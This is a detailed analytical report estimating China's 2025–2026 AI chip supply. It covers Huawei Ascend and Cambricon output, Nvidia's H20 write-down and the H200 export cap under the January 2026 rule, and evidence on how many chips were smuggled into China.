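Analysts disagree about how many Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025 and the mix of models. Epoch AI collected estimates from SemiAnalysis, the investment firm Bernstein, Bloomberg and the US Commerce Department. The last two columns of the table are based on the number of dies per chip and Epoch AI's ratings, in which a 910B has about 35 percent of an H100's computing power and a 910C has about 77 percent.

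| Estimate | 910B | 910C | Total | Dies | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 1.46 million | 560,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 1.05 million | 390,000 |
| Bloomberg | Not given | 300,000 | Not given | At least 600,000 | At least 230,000 |
| Commerce Department | Not given | Not given | 200,000 | 200,000–400,000 | 70,000–150,000 |
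| Epoch AI's own | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 1.4 million | 530,000 |

SemiAnalysis's and Bernstein's totals differ by only 15 percent, but SemiAnalysis's chip mix has more than 40 percent more computing power because it includes nearly twice as many 910Cs. Epoch AI favors SemiAnalysis's 910C estimate because SemiAnalysis explains its reasoning in detail, while the press reports only the results of the other estimates.

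The Commerce Department's figure is the outlier. Epoch AI suggests that it may count only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. Taken literally, that seems too strict. The Chinese memory maker CXMT had shipped hardly any HBM by September 2025, so Huawei could not have finished 200,000 chips with Chinese memory. The figure makes more sense if it counts chips with SMIC dies, whatever memory they used. Both it and a total of 800,000 could then be correct, with TSMC dies in the other 600,000 chips.

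Timing may also have contributed, since the department gave its figure in June, when officials may not have known how much memory Huawei had stockpiled. Accounts also differ on what the figure covers. McGuire describes it as a figure for all Chinese AI chips, while *AI export controls are needed to stop Chinese dominance*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, attributes it to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and applies it to Huawei alone. The administration also had a reason to prefer a low number, because a low number made export controls look effective. SemiAnalysis supports tighter controls too, but it published the highest estimate and called 200,000 "significantly off the mark".

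Reported revenue gives another reason to doubt that Huawei sold only 200,000 chips. Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry* puts Huawei's AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion in 2025. That averages about $9,300 per chip if Huawei sold 805,000, $10,700 if it sold 700,000, and $37,500 if it sold 200,000. The last figure is about what Nvidia charges for a Blackwell. Some of the revenue may come from complete servers, but most of it would have to for 200,000 to be plausible. Huawei has not published the revenue figure in audited accounts, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

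Errors in secondhand accounts make the range of estimates look wider than it is. McGuire writes that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025 because of the memory shortage. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000 for 2025 and forecast 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026. McGuire also presents 800,000 chips as an aggressive scenario, "double the highest public estimates", but SemiAnalysis had published nearly the same number as its main estimate three months earlier.

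The disagreement was smaller for 2024. SemiAnalysis and Bernstein both estimated the number of 910Bs at 450,000, and the Chinese outlet 36kr reported about 400,000. The *Financial Times* figure was only 200,000.

### Cambricon's unit count

Cambricon's audited annual report, *2025年年度报告* (寒武纪, 2026), gives revenue of 6.497 billion yuan for 2025, up 453 percent. The company reported producing 127,673 units and selling 117,436. These totals include small "edge" chips for devices outside data centres, so Epoch AI has to subtract them to count AI accelerators, nearly all of which are Siyuan 590s.

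The calculation starts with the previous year:

1. Unit sales grew by 201.57 percent in 2025, so 2024 sales were 117,436 ÷ 3.0157, or about 38,900.
2. Production grew by 409.84 percent, so 2024 production was 127,673 ÷ 5.0984, or about 25,000. Epoch AI takes this as the number of Siyuan 590s sold in 2024, because outside estimates were 25,000 to 26,000.
3. The remaining 13,900 units sold in 2024 were therefore edge chips. They brought in 6.54 million yuan, or about 471 yuan ($65) each.
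4. Edge revenue in 2025 was 3.39 million yuan. At 471 yuan each, that is about 7,200 chips.
5. Subtracting these from total sales gives 117,436 − 7,200 ≈ 110,000 Siyuan 590s.

The second step is the weakest. If the production figure covers every product, as the sales figure does, some of the 25,000 units were edge chips and Cambricon must have met part of its 2024 sales from stock. The price of 471 yuan would then be wrong, but even a large error in it changes the result by less than 10 percent. If edge chips sold for half as much, Cambricon sold about 103,000 AI chips in 2025, and if it sold no edge chips at all, it sold 117,436. Published estimates for Huawei differ by a factor of four.

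The implied price is also plausible. Revenue from data-centre products was 6.48 billion yuan, or about 59,000 yuan ($8,500) per chip. Press reports in September 2025 gave a market price of 60,000 to 80,000 yuan, and large customers usually pay less. The implied price was 26 percent higher than in 2024. In that year one customer, widely thought to be ByteDance, provided 79 percent of revenue and could probably bargain for a discount.

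Cambricon's figures also help test Epoch AI's assumption that Huawei received 80 percent of China's HBM stockpile. Each Siyuan 590 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, so 110,000 of them contain 8.8 million gigabytes, about 4 percent of the 208 million in the stockpile. That would fit easily into the remaining 20 percent. The other Chinese designers publish too little to show whether their needs would fit too.

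Cambricon still sells far less computing power than Huawei. Epoch AI rates a Siyuan 590 at 26 percent of an H100, so Cambricon's 2025 sales equal about 29,000 H100s, compared with 530,000 for Huawei.

### Output in 2026

Bloomberg reported that Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026. The company's unaudited *2026年第三季度报告* (寒武纪, 2026) gives revenue of 9.526 billion yuan for the first nine months, equal to about 162,000 chips at the 2025 price. In an October notice to investors, Cambricon restated its full-year target of at least 13.5 billion yuan, or about 230,000 chips at the same price. Selling 500,000 chips for that sum would require an average price of 27,000 yuan, less than half the 2025 level.

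Cambricon may still be making many more chips than it sells. Its inventory reached 11.665 billion yuan at the end of September, 41 percent more than in June (郑, 2026, *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元*). Even valued at cost, this inventory exceeded Cambricon's revenue for the first nine months of the year. It may consist of finished chips, dies waiting for memory, or parts bought early. Cambricon's targets imply revenue of at least 27 billion yuan in 2027 if it only just meets the 2026 target. That equals about 460,000 chips at the 2025 price, so 500,000 looks more like a figure for 2027 sales.

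For Huawei, forecasts for 2026 range from a collapse to a doubling. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025. CXMT would then make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. McGuire assumed 1 million Ascends in a middle scenario and 2 million in an aggressive one. Epoch AI's later estimate is 1.5 million, the same number that the *Wall Street Journal* reported Huawei expected to ship. It adds up the memory available from each source:

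| Chip | Source of memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese memory other than HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are close to what Patel and colleagues predicted. Their forecast of a decline looks wrong mainly because Huawei avoided the HBM bottleneck with the 950PR. That chip seems to use something like LPDDR, a cheaper memory common in phones, which CXMT already made in large quantities. This memory supplies data at half the speed of the 910C's HBM, so Huawei sells the chip for the stage in which a model reads a user's prompt, when memory speed matters less. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading language models.

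The estimate for the 910C depends on how much of the stockpile Huawei had left. Epoch AI starts with 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes, of which 80 percent, or 166 million gigabytes, went to Huawei. It then subtracts the memory in about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs made in late 2024 and 2025, allowing for a packaging yield of 80 percent:

(300,000 × 64 + 610,000 × 128) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 122 million gigabytes.

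The remaining 45 million gigabytes are enough for 280,000 910Cs at the same yield. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because it thinks smuggled HBM replaced some of the stockpile in 2025. It bases the smuggling estimate on unexplained jumps in the monthly revenue of two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, which analysts allege sent restricted memory to China. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative.

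Small changes in these inputs have large effects. If Huawei received 70 percent of the stockpile instead of 80 percent, it had enough left for 150,000 910Cs rather than 280,000. Even with an 80 percent share, it would have had enough left for only about 30,000 if it also drew on the 13 million stacks for all the chips SemiAnalysis counts in 2024. The 950PR figure comes from a report of Huawei's plans, which the company may not have met.

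SMIC's capacity is unlikely to limit Ascend 950 production. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate require 2.14 million dies. At 50 working dies per wafer, that is about 43,000 wafers a year, or 3,600 a month, out of SMIC's monthly capacity of 60,000.

Statements from late 2026 don't yet favour one estimate over another. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei acknowledged in September that it couldn't make enough Ascends to meet demand, which would be true whether it made 300,000 chips or 1.5 million. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CXMT's third-quarter revenue was seven times that of a year earlier, and that the company credited higher output as well as higher prices. But that revenue combines HBM with ordinary memory. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing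 the AI chip, so any recent growth in CXMT's HBM production would also come too late to add to chip output for most of 2026.

### Percentages of Nvidia's output

Published comparisons put Huawei's 2026 output anywhere from under 1 percent to 25 percent of its American rivals'. The figures vary mostly because the sources count different things.

| Source | Huawei chips included | Compared with | Measure | Huawei's share |
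|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | All 1.5 million | Nvidia | Number of chips | 25% |
| Epoch AI | All 1.5 million | Nvidia | H100-equivalents | Under 4% |
| Epoch AI | Only those with Chinese HBM | Nvidia | Memory bandwidth | 1.4% |
| Epoch AI | Only those with Chinese HBM | Nvidia | H100-equivalents | About 0.5% |
| McGuire, aggressive scenario | 2 million | Nvidia | Processing performance | 4–5% |
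| Institute for Progress | A range | All US output | B300-equivalents | 1–2% |

Epoch AI's first two figures describe the same chips. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, so Huawei makes about a quarter as many. The average Ascend has 0.59 of an H100's computing power and the average Nvidia chip has 3.9, so

(1.5 ÷ 5.9) × (0.59 ÷ 3.9) ≈ 3.8 percent.

The lower figures estimate what Huawei could make if it had no foreign memory and no substitute for HBM. They are useful for judging how far China can supply itself, but quoting 0.5 percent as Huawei's actual output in 2026 would understate it about sevenfold.

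The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates Huawei's production at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s and total US production at 6.89 million. Feith (2026) cited these figures in Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream*, but added no new evidence for them. In 4-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format for running models, an Ascend 950 is about 15 percent as fast as a B300. At that ratio, the institute's range equals roughly 420,000 to 1.1 million Ascend 950s, so the institute probably also assumes fewer chips than Epoch AI does.

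Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts the share below 1 percent, based on 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips. That number matches the reported plan for the 950PR alone, so it leaves out half of Epoch AI's total. Even that many chips, at 15 percent of a B300 each, would be about 1.6 percent of the institute's US total. To get below 1 percent, Perry World House must have used a larger US total or rated the chips lower.

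Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). That can be true even if Huawei makes less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia does worldwide, because export rules and Chinese government pressure had cut Nvidia's sales in China. Huawei based the claim on its own data and conceded that Nvidia's Chinese market share was hard to measure. Ordinary sales figures would also leave out smuggled chips.

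## Nvidia's H20 and H200: export rules read alongside company accounts

How many chips Huawei sells in China depends partly on what Nvidia can sell there. In April 2025 the US government restricted sales of the H20, Nvidia's weakened chip for China, and in January 2026 it created a way for Nvidia to sell the far more powerful H200 there. Nvidia has to tell shareholders when a rule costs it a large sum, and an analyst can convert that sum into a number of chips.

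### The H20 charge

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. On 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. The government sent this notice to the company and published no rule, so the public learned of it from the 8-K that Nvidia filed on 15 April. In the filing, Nvidia warned of up to $5.5 billion in charges for inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves. Six weeks later it reported a charge of $4.5 billion, lower than expected because the company had found other uses for some of the materials.

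About $1.9 billion of that charge was for H20 inventory that Nvidia already held, and most of the other $2.6 billion was for purchase commitments that it no longer needed. Only the $1.9 billion can be converted into a count of chips that existed.

The number depends on what an H20 cost to make:

- at $3,200 each, $1.9 billion is about 600,000 chips;
- at $2,700 each, it is about 700,000.

Dividing by the selling price of $10,000 to $13,000 would undercount the chips, giving 146,000 to 190,000, because that price includes a profit Nvidia never made on them. Dividing the whole $4.5 billion by the production cost gives 1.4 million to 1.7 million, which is too many because that total includes parts not yet made into chips.

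A later sale can be used to check the production cost. In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of the charge. If $180 million was the full cost of those chips, making an H20 cost 28 percent of its sale price. Production costs of $2,700 to $3,200 would then imply prices of about $9,800 to $11,600, a range that overlaps with the prices in press reports.

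Nvidia's estimate of its lost sales is also consistent with the count. The company said it had been unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20s in the April quarter and would lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. At $10,000 to $13,000 each, the total of about $10.5 billion is equivalent to 810,000 to 1.05 million chips. The stock could have supplied most of them, and the cancelled purchases could have supplied the rest.

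The estimate of 600,000 to 700,000 assumes the whole $1.9 billion was for finished chips. Some of it was probably for unfinished chips or loose memory. If a quarter of the money was for those, Nvidia had only 450,000 to 530,000 finished H20s.

The US government began licensing H20 sales again in August 2025, but few sales followed, so the licences alone would have been a poor forecast. In the quarter to October, Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s, according to VectorShift, or roughly 4,000 to 5,000 chips, compared with about 404,000 in the April quarter. Nvidia said large orders had never arrived, and blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition.

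### The January 2026 rule

On 13 January 2026 BIS issued a rule under which it would consider licences, case by case, for sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The next day President Donald Trump put a 25 percent import tariff on those two chips, according to CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026).

Under the rule, a company may send China no more than half of what it has shipped of each product for use in the United States, counted from the product's first US shipment to the date of the licence application. BIS measures these amounts in total processing performance, a standard measure of computing power, but for a single model this is the same as counting chips.

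An independent laboratory in the United States also has to test the chips before export. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must enter the United States for this test on their way to China, and the government can collect its tariff when they arrive. CNAS suggests that this arrangement may be a way around the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

The third condition concerns US supply. An applicant has to certify, with "necessary supporting data", that exports to China won't reduce it. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report by the Institute for Progress, quotes the certification, which has two parts:

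- the exports will not delay any US customer's order for any of the applicant's advanced chips, taking normal lead times into account;
- they will not divert global foundry capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for users in the United States.

Both parts protect only chips for use in the United States. A US company's order for a European data centre may not count unless the data centre serves American users.

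Applicants must also certify that military-linked and blacklisted organisations will not get access to the chips. CNAS doubts that anyone can enforce this once the chips are in China, especially when a prohibited user can rent them remotely.

Applicants send their sales and supply data to BIS, which keeps licence applications confidential. Outsiders can read the formula for the cap, but they have to estimate every number in it.

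### How many H200s the cap allows

CNAS and IFP both calculate

cap = Hopper GPUs sold × H200s' share × US share × ½.

| | CNAS | IFP |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper GPUs sold by the end of 2025 | 4.3 million | 4.3 million |
| H200s among them | 2.0 million | About 2.1 million |
| Share sold for US use | 85% | 75% |
| Cap on H200s | 850,000 | 787,500 |
| Cap on AMD's MI325X | About 40,000 H200-equivalents | 29,600 chips |
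| Published total | Almost 900,000 | 817,000 to 1 million |

IFP set its upper figure at 1 million in case Nvidia sold more H200s than Epoch AI counted or American buyers bought more than 75 percent of them.

The two results are close partly because both start from Epoch AI's 4.3 million Hoppers, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. They differ mainly in the US share they assume. IFP uses 75 percent, which is roughly the US share of all the world's AI computing power, including China's. CNAS excludes China because US rules had barred H200 sales there, which is the better method for this chip. It gets 74.4 ÷ (74.4 + 11.5) ≈ 87 percent and lowers that to 85. With a US share of 85 percent, IFP's other figures would give a cap of about 890,000 H200s.

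The least certain input is the H200's share of Hopper sales. Both think tanks put it at about half, but Nvidia has never reported H200 sales separately from H100 sales. Using CNAS's US share, an H200 share of 40 percent would lower the cap to about 730,000, and 60 percent would raise it to 1.1 million. That range is several times wider than the gap between the two think tanks' estimates of the cap.

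Comparisons between the cap and China's own production are even less reliable. CNAS puts the cap at roughly twice what Chinese factories would make in 2026, while IFP puts it at about four times. CNAS averaged two forecasts to estimate that Chinese output would equal 390,000 H200s. Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's output at 1.5 million Ascends, equal in processing power to about 885,000 H100s or the same number of H200s. By that estimate, the cap would about match Huawei's output alone.

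The cap is also not a firm limit. CNAS points out that the administration can change the rule or approve exports above the threshold.

### Whether exports take chips from US buyers

BIS requires applicants to certify that they won't reduce US supply, but the rule contains no method for checking this. IFP proposes a test that treats chips already in stock separately from chips that Nvidia would have to make.

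For existing stock, IFP asks whether any US customer would buy the chips at the price offered to China. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in late 2025 and made about 250,000 more by early March 2026, so it had up to 950,000 if it sold none in that time. American demand seemed low, as combined sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, 700,000 chips would take more than seven years to sell.

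Some evidence points the other way. The median price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later. Chinese buyers were reportedly offered the chip for $27,000, below US online prices of $30,000 to $34,000. Some American companies might have bought at $27,000, although the largest may already have been able to pay less. IFP concludes that the public evidence of diversion from stock is weak and that BIS should ask applicants for their private orders and prices.

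IFP's test for stock is stricter than the rule. It counts a diversion if even one US customer would have bought at the Chinese price. The rule's certification concerns delays to orders, so it doesn't cover a company that never placed one.

New production is different because it uses scarce manufacturing inputs. IFP counts a diversion if three conditions hold:

1. The chips for China and the chips for US customers need at least one of the same inputs.
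2. At least one of those shared inputs is in short supply.
3. The inputs would otherwise have gone into chips for US customers.

The first condition clearly holds. The H200 and Nvidia's B200 use the same kind of eight-layer HBM stack, so Nvidia can move stacks from one chip to the other. The sharing is less direct for processor wafers. TSMC makes the H200 and the newest chips on different nodes, but 85 to 90 percent of the equipment is the same, so continuing to produce the H200 can delay converting older lines to 3 nanometres.

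The second condition also held in 2026, at least for memory and advanced wafers, and one scarce input is enough to meet it. The case is weaker for packaging, because the H200 uses CoWoS-S, the less scarce of TSMC's two main processes.

IFP's best evidence for the third condition comes from March 2026. While Nvidia was waiting for Beijing to approve imports, it reportedly stopped making H200s and moved the capacity to Vera Rubin, which American customers wanted in large numbers. This shows that the capacity had another use, but not that all of it would have served the United States, which has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power. IFP's conclusion that new H200 production would almost certainly divert some US supply is sound, but the amount is much less certain.

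### The claim that 100,000 H200s displace 75,000 B200s

IFP estimates that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s. An H200 carries six stacks of HBM and a B200 carries eight, so

100,000 × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if HBM is what limits production and memory makers can't supply any more. IFP calls its figures the maximum trade-off. The table repeats the calculation for the other two inputs, based on 29 H200s or 14 Blackwells per packaging wafer and on the assumption that Hopper and Blackwell dies are about the same size. The last column follows from IFP's estimate that making each H200 means losing B200s with 1.7 times its computing power, which implies that a B200 is about 2.3 times as powerful as an H200.

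| Scarce input | One H200 uses | One B200 uses | B200s displaced by 100,000 H200s | Computing power lost for each unit exported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 6 stacks | 8 stacks | 75,000 | 1.7 |
| Processor wafers | 1 die | 2 dies | 50,000 | 1.1 |
| Packaging | 1/29 of a wafer | 1/14 of a wafer | 48,000 | 1.1 |

IFP also claims that the United States loses more computing power than China gains. If three-quarters of the lost B200s would have gone to American users, this is true only when memory is the bottleneck. The US loss is then about 1.3 times China's gain, compared with a little over 0.8 times when wafers or packaging are the bottleneck.

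The comparison with the B200 also becomes less useful as Nvidia moves to newer chips. The B300 uses taller memory stacks, and Rubin uses HBM4. Memory makers can shift production between these types of memory, but they plan production well in advance. IFP therefore expects a short run of H200s to affect newer chips less than sustained production would.

### The arguments for selling

Nvidia has said that licensed H200 sales to China would not affect its ability to supply American customers. The evidence mostly supports this for chips already in stock. The claim is too strong for new production, though the early 2026 run had only a small effect. Its 250,000 H200s displaced at most 187,500 B200s, or about 3 percent of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expected Nvidia to make in 2026.

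The stock also reduces the displacement caused by exporting up to the cap. If Nvidia sold China 850,000 H200s and took the first 700,000 from the stock it held in late 2025, only 150,000 would require new production. Applying the 75 percent ratio to all 850,000 would overstate the displacement more than fivefold.

Huang has also made a broader argument for Nvidia about competition in the Chinese market, which he estimated at about $50 billion a year. He has argued that a ban gives this revenue to Huawei, which can spend it on better chips, and pushes Chinese developers away from Nvidia's software. Beijing's behaviour gives the argument some support, since it limited H200 imports to reduce dependence on American technology. But the same policy suggests sales would not keep Chinese companies on Nvidia's chips for long. CNAS argues that Beijing was keeping the option to cut off US imports once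 its own industry could replace them.

IFP's test measures only whether an export takes chips from American buyers, so it doesn't settle this argument. Someone could accept its result and still think the revenue or the influence was worth the loss. CNAS objects to the exports mainly because of what China could do with the computing power, and that objection would remain even if Nvidia had unlimited supply.

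### What Washington licensed, Beijing accepted and Nvidia shipped

Demand looked strong at first, with IFP reporting that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s by January 2026. In May, Reuters reported that the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put the limit at 100,000 chips per company. If all ten were licensed for the full amount, the total would be 1 million chips, the top of IFP's range for the cap.

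Few chips went to China in the first half of the year. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). He was including Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Meanwhile, Washington was licensing more buyers, as Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*.

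Beijing was the obstacle, and its position is harder to follow because it published no rule. CNAS found that in January Chinese customs officials were reportedly telling agents that H200s could not enter China, while other officials told technology companies not to buy them unless necessary. In July *The Information* reported that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, for training AI models. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electrical power to run them.

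Nvidia then gave the first firm figure on its November earnings call. Interim chief executive Colette Kress said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) carries a Bloomberg report of the same remarks, so the two articles are one source for the figure. Nvidia had forecast total revenue of $108.0 billion for the quarter, assuming no data-centre compute revenue from China. The China sales were about 2 percent of the quarter's data-centre revenue and nearly a third of the amount by which Nvidia beat its forecast.

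At $27,000 per chip, $2.4 billion is about 89,000 H200s. The true number is lower if Nvidia sold some of them inside complete servers. It could be higher if the total includes H20s, which are also Hopper chips and much cheaper. The estimate fits Reuters's report that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. It is also about a tenth of the US cap, so Beijing's restrictions kept sales far below what the US rule allowed.

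A report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting entry to the mainland is much harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Two anonymous sources gave Reuters that figure in early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At $27,000 each, the chips would be worth $16.2 billion, almost seven times Nvidia's reported sales to China that quarter. The timing is also hard to reconcile, because Kessler said in July that very few had reached Hong Kong. Almost all of them would have had to arrive within 16 weeks, and American laboratories would have had to test about 37,000 a week before they did.

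The chips may still belong to Nvidia. By Epoch AI's figures, an H200 costs about $3,400 to produce, so 600,000 of them would add only $2.1 billion to Nvidia's inventory. That fits within the $6.9 billion of finished goods it held in July. Server makers may instead have bought some of the chips, with Nvidia recording the sales in another country, or the sources may have confused chips in Hong Kong with Nvidia's whole H200 stock. The first explanation fits the accounts best, but it doesn't show how so many chips could have been tested so quickly.

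| Stage | H200s | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese orders by January 2026 | Over 2 million | Press reports cited by IFP |
| US cap | About 790,000 to 1 million | Estimates by CNAS and IFP |
| US licences | Up to 1 million | Ten companies at up to 100,000 each |
| Beijing's approvals | Possibly under 200,000 | Press report in July |
| Nvidia's sales to China, quarter to 25 October | About 89,000 | $2.4 billion at $27,000 each |
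| Chips waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Two anonymous sources |

These figures can't be added together, since the chips in Hong Kong may overlap with those that Washington licensed and Nvidia sold.

Kress did not explain why shipments had stopped or whether they would resume. Weak demand is an unlikely reason, because by the end of October sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is over $100,000 per GPU, including its share of the server. Chinese companies were also turning to a chip that Nvidia could sell without these restrictions. Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. An analyst who followed only H200 licences would miss these orders, which had not yet been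 delivered.

The number of licences is also a poor measure of how carefully BIS checked the buyers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the Commerce Department had cleared New Matrix, a Beijing company with empty offices and ties to a blacklisted firm, to assemble H200 servers. Both accounts conflict with the strict screening described in the January rule, but they are hard to check because licence files are confidential.

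If Nvidia owns the chips in Hong Kong, its later accounts may show it. Nvidia had to record a loss on the H20 once it could no longer expect to sell its inventory. A write-down of about $2 billion on Hopper inventory would support the figure of 600,000. If there is no write-down, that would prove little, because Nvidia can sell H200s in other countries.

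## Estimating how many chips were smuggled into China

Nvidia's accounts include its legal sales to China, but they record a chip that smugglers later take there as an ordinary sale to a customer elsewhere. Analysts also can't estimate the number of smuggled chips by subtracting known buyers' purchases from total output, because smuggled chips are too small a share of the total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 660,000 H100s, roughly 3 percent of the world's total. Epoch AI's counts of Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips had errors of more than 3 percent.

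US exporters must file details of their shipments, but the government keeps the filings confidential, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Outsiders therefore start from publicly known cases and estimate how many others there were.

### Indictments

The largest case concerns servers made by Supermicro. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that an unnamed company bought about $2.5 billion of them in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, or about $31,000 per chip, and that half of the chips were B200s. The table applies that price and mix to three readings of the indictment.

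| Value of servers that reached China | Basis | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $510 million | The amount prosecutors tie to specific weeks | 16,000 | 29,000 |
| $1.25 billion | Bottom of Epoch AI's range | 40,000 | 70,000 |
| $2.5 billion | Everything the company bought | 80,000 | 141,000 |

Epoch AI uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion because the indictment says that most of the servers went to China. The $510 million is a firmer minimum, but it covers only about three weeks. Those weeks were unusually busy, so an analyst can't scale them up to a full year. At that pace, the company would have spent the whole $2.5 billion in about 15 weeks, but Fortune (2026) reports that it bought only $99.7 million of servers in Supermicro's fiscal 2024.

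An indictment is an accusation, not proof, and Epoch AI cites a plea deal in only one of the cases it lists, which involved 1,776 H100s. Court papers also omit undiscovered schemes and contain little information about the current year.

### Tenders and trade records

Chinese universities and research institutes publish many of their purchases. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, searched these records for July 2025 to January 2026 and found at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. An invitation to tender shows only that an institution wanted the chips. A contract award also names a supplier and a price, about $30,000 per chip in these cases, but it doesn't prove delivery. A supplier may also fill an order with chips that entered China before the US restricted them.

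The 56 chips are a tiny fraction of any estimate of the total. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers brought about 280,000 chips into China in 2025, or 140,000 in an average half-year. Private companies, which probably buy most of the chips, don't have to publish tenders, and C4ADS counted only chips that a document named. Tenders can therefore help show which institutions want which models, but they are nearly useless for estimating how many chips were smuggled.

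C4ADS had a similar problem with commercial trade data. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is about the price of one eight-GPU server.

National customs totals cover far more trade but don't identify the chips. In a September 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, Isabel Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $31,000 to $42,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 76,000 to 103,000 chips.

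That conversion assumes that the whole difference consists of smuggled AI servers, which the records can't establish. Customs categories mix AI servers with ordinary ones. Importing countries also usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they were sent, so a server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could count as a Malaysian export to Singapore and a Chinese import from Malaysia. Epoch AI calls the data "consistent with" smuggling on this scale, which is about the strongest claim the data can support. The same chips may also appear in the indictments, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

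A jump in one country's imports is weak evidence of smuggling. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, 366 percent more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of those computers may have gone on to China, but companies were also building data centres in Malaysia, and buyers were hurrying to import chips before a planned US rule took effect.

### Press investigations and resale prices

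Journalists have found evidence inside China that prosecutors and customs officials rarely see, such as sales contracts and accounts from sellers. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that Chinese sellers had sold over $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in the three months after the United States restricted the H20. According to a repost of the article, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, the figure was based partly on sales contracts.

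To estimate the number of chips, an analyst has to divide that sum by the price in China, which includes the smugglers' markup. Epoch AI estimates 24,000 chips, which implies a price of about $42,000 each. Using the $31,000 price from the Supermicro case would give 32,000 chips, a third more. Epoch AI also writes that Chinese resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which would lower the count to between 16,000 and 21,000.

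For 2024, Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites interviews by The Information with people in eight smuggling networks. Each network provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million, so together they sold at least $800 million of chips. One reported order of 2,400 H100s cost $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, the eight networks sold at least 16,000 H100s. This figure leaves out networks that the reporters didn't find, but it could count some chips twice if the networks traded with one another.

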